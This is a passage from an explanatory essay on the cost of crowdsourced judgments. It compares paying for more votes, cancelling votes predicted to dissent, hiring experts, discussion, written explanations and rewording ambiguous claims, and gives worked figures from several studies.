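This formula gives the average progress per vote from the discussion of close claims, so the buyer is in effect paying for evidence. Compared with a vote from someone who is right 60% of the time, a vote from someone who is right 70% of the time is worth 4 times as much. At 80% accuracy a vote is worth 10 times as much, and at 90%, 22 times. A senior investigator's vote is worth 2.1 times a junior's, so it is better value at 1.5 times the price.

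Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis intend the formula to set pay rates for whole pools, and they assume that pay doesn't affect effort. If the formula were applied claim by claim, raters would earn almost nothing for votes on the most divisive claims and would avoid those claims. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis recommend a base payment with a bonus for accuracy.

The 98% figure depends on every alert being equally hard, which is unlikely for real alerts. On any alert that most juniors get wrong, a larger lead will make the verdict worse, as it did for the bird photographs. Accuracy is also a misleading measure of skill here, because only 19.2% of the alerts deserved escalation. An investigator who called every alert harmless would be right 80.8% of the time, more often than the average junior, but would never catch a money launderer. The bank should compare the cost of missing a launderer with the cost of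 a false alarm before it decides which votes to buy.

### Cancelling votes before anyone casts them

Another way to save money is to plan several votes per question and then cancel some. Liao and colleagues, working with their two collections of street photographs, tried to predict which planned votes would end up in the minority.

| | EuroCity Persons | Zenseact Open Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 196,446 | 16,000 |
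| Workers | 94 | 18 |
| Answers | 1,035,840 | 175,962 |
| Average time per answer | 0.9 seconds | 1.1 seconds |

A vote's chance of dissenting depended mainly on how ambiguous the image was and on who was voting. The cancelling program estimates both from past answers, along with the difficulty of each type of question. In a simulation on the EuroCity answers, it worked as follows:

1. For the first 36 hours, let every planned vote go ahead.
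2. After that, consider cancelling a vote only if the program has data on both the worker and the question, and the question already has at least three yes-or-no votes with less than 20% dissent.
3. Cancel the vote if its predicted chance of dissenting is above a set level.
4. Update the predictions every hour.

The program cancelled 35% of the votes and kept more than 99.9% of the original majority labels. This saved about 92 hours of work, or $920 at $10 an hour. Updating the predictions only once a day reduced the saving to 13%. For the same number of cancelled votes, the program preserved the labels better than random cancellation did.

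Random cancellation is a weak baseline, however. The questions had 5.3 planned answers on average and nearly always at least five, so most had exactly five. Once three of five answers agree, the other two can't change the majority. If 4.2% of answers dissent, as they did here, stopping at three matching answers would save about 37% of the votes on the five-answer questions without changing any majority. This rule requires no predictions about workers, but like the simulation, it requires answers to arrive one after another.

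One objection is that the method counts as successful whenever it reproduces the old majority, even when that majority was wrong, and that it saves money by removing dissent. Liao and colleagues accept that a dissenting answer can be valuable, especially if the method for combining answers allows for workers' systematic mistakes. They reply that the platform uses the majority label as its working truth, so they aimed to preserve that label at a lower cost.

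That goal is reasonable when the question is whether a shape in a photograph is a pedestrian and the customer only wants the majority label, but it is a poor one for a contested claim. When 55% of users support a claim, the first three votes are unanimous 26% of the time, and the program could then start canceling votes from people it predicts will disagree. On the moderator's forum, it might cancel one group's votes more than anyone else's because that group often dissents. The remaining votes would overstate agreement among the users, and nobody could discover the bias from those votes alone.

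The cuts also fall unevenly on the workers. At the 35% level, 68 of the 87 workers in the simulation lost some work, and nine of them lost more than half. Liao and colleagues advise platforms to monitor this and to cancel fewer votes if the losses become too concentrated. Stopping by the vote count alone would probably spread the cuts more evenly, since it would not single out likely dissenters.

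### Experts, discussion and clearer questions

The money for more votes could instead pay for an expert. Suppose an expert who is right 95% of the time charges $30. A lead-rule poll at 5 cents a vote reaches the same accuracy for an average of $1.85 if raters are right 60% of the time, $6.80 if they are right 55% of the time, and $167 if they are right 51% of the time. The poll and the expert cost the same when raters are right about 52.4% of the time, so the poll is usually cheaper.

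The crowd was also cheap for news articles. Eight laypeople agreed with fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another, and they would cost 67 cents in total at half a minute each and $10 an hour. Paying $30 for an expert is worthwhile mainly when most raters may be wrong or share the same mistake. Experts also make mistakes. In Gourabathina and colleagues' study, individual physicians agreed with the majority of three physicians only about 90% of the time, even though that majority included their own votes.

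A buyer can poll first and send only undecided claims to an expert. With a required lead of 15 and a cap of 269 votes, about 9% of polls on a claim with 55% support end without a verdict. On average, the votes cost at most $6.80 per claim and the expert adds about $2.70, for a total under $10. This doesn't suit a moderator who wants to know what most users think of a comment, since an expert's opinion is only one more vote.

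A 15-minute discussion among five raters paid $10 an hour costs $12.50, the price of 250 votes. It could be worth the money if one rater has noticed something the others missed, such as a wrong shadow in a faked photograph. But it can't replace 250 votes in an opinion poll, because people who have just persuaded one another no longer vote independently. Raters should vote blind before they talk, so that the buyer has results from before and after the discussion.

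Written explanations offer some of the benefits of discussion without letting raters influence one another. At 60 cents each, five explanations cost $3, as much as 60 plain votes. Jiang and colleagues collected at least ten for each of 122 sentence pairs and found that the variety of words levelled off after about five. They measured vocabulary rather than reasons, but the result suggests that about five explanations is a sensible start.

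The explanations showed that raters were sometimes answering different questions. In one pair, the context is that most pundits side with the commentator George Stephanopoulos, who argues that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. The statement is that Stephanopoulos has a very large following among pundits because of this position. About 40% of the weighted answers were that the statement was true, 30% that it was false and 30% that it could be either. Some raters had considered whether the following was very large, and others whether the position on air strikes was the reason for it. In 15 pairs, such a difference was the only cause of disagreement the researchers identified. Raters chose a single answer in 83% of responses, so most of them weren't wavering.

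When a claim is ambiguous, rewriting it can be the cheapest option. The statement that a park "used to be named after Corbett" would need about 4,700 votes to identify its most popular answer, which would cost $235 at 5 cents each. It contains two simpler claims. If 80% of raters agreed on each of them, seven votes per claim would be enough, and all fourteen would cost 70 cents. Spending another $3 on explanations to find out where the ambiguity lies would bring the total to $3.70.

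Buyers can also test several ways of posing the same task. Dai and colleagues built a program that switches between versions of a task as answers come in, and report that it made half as many errors as the best earlier method. Always using the single best version did much worse than switching.
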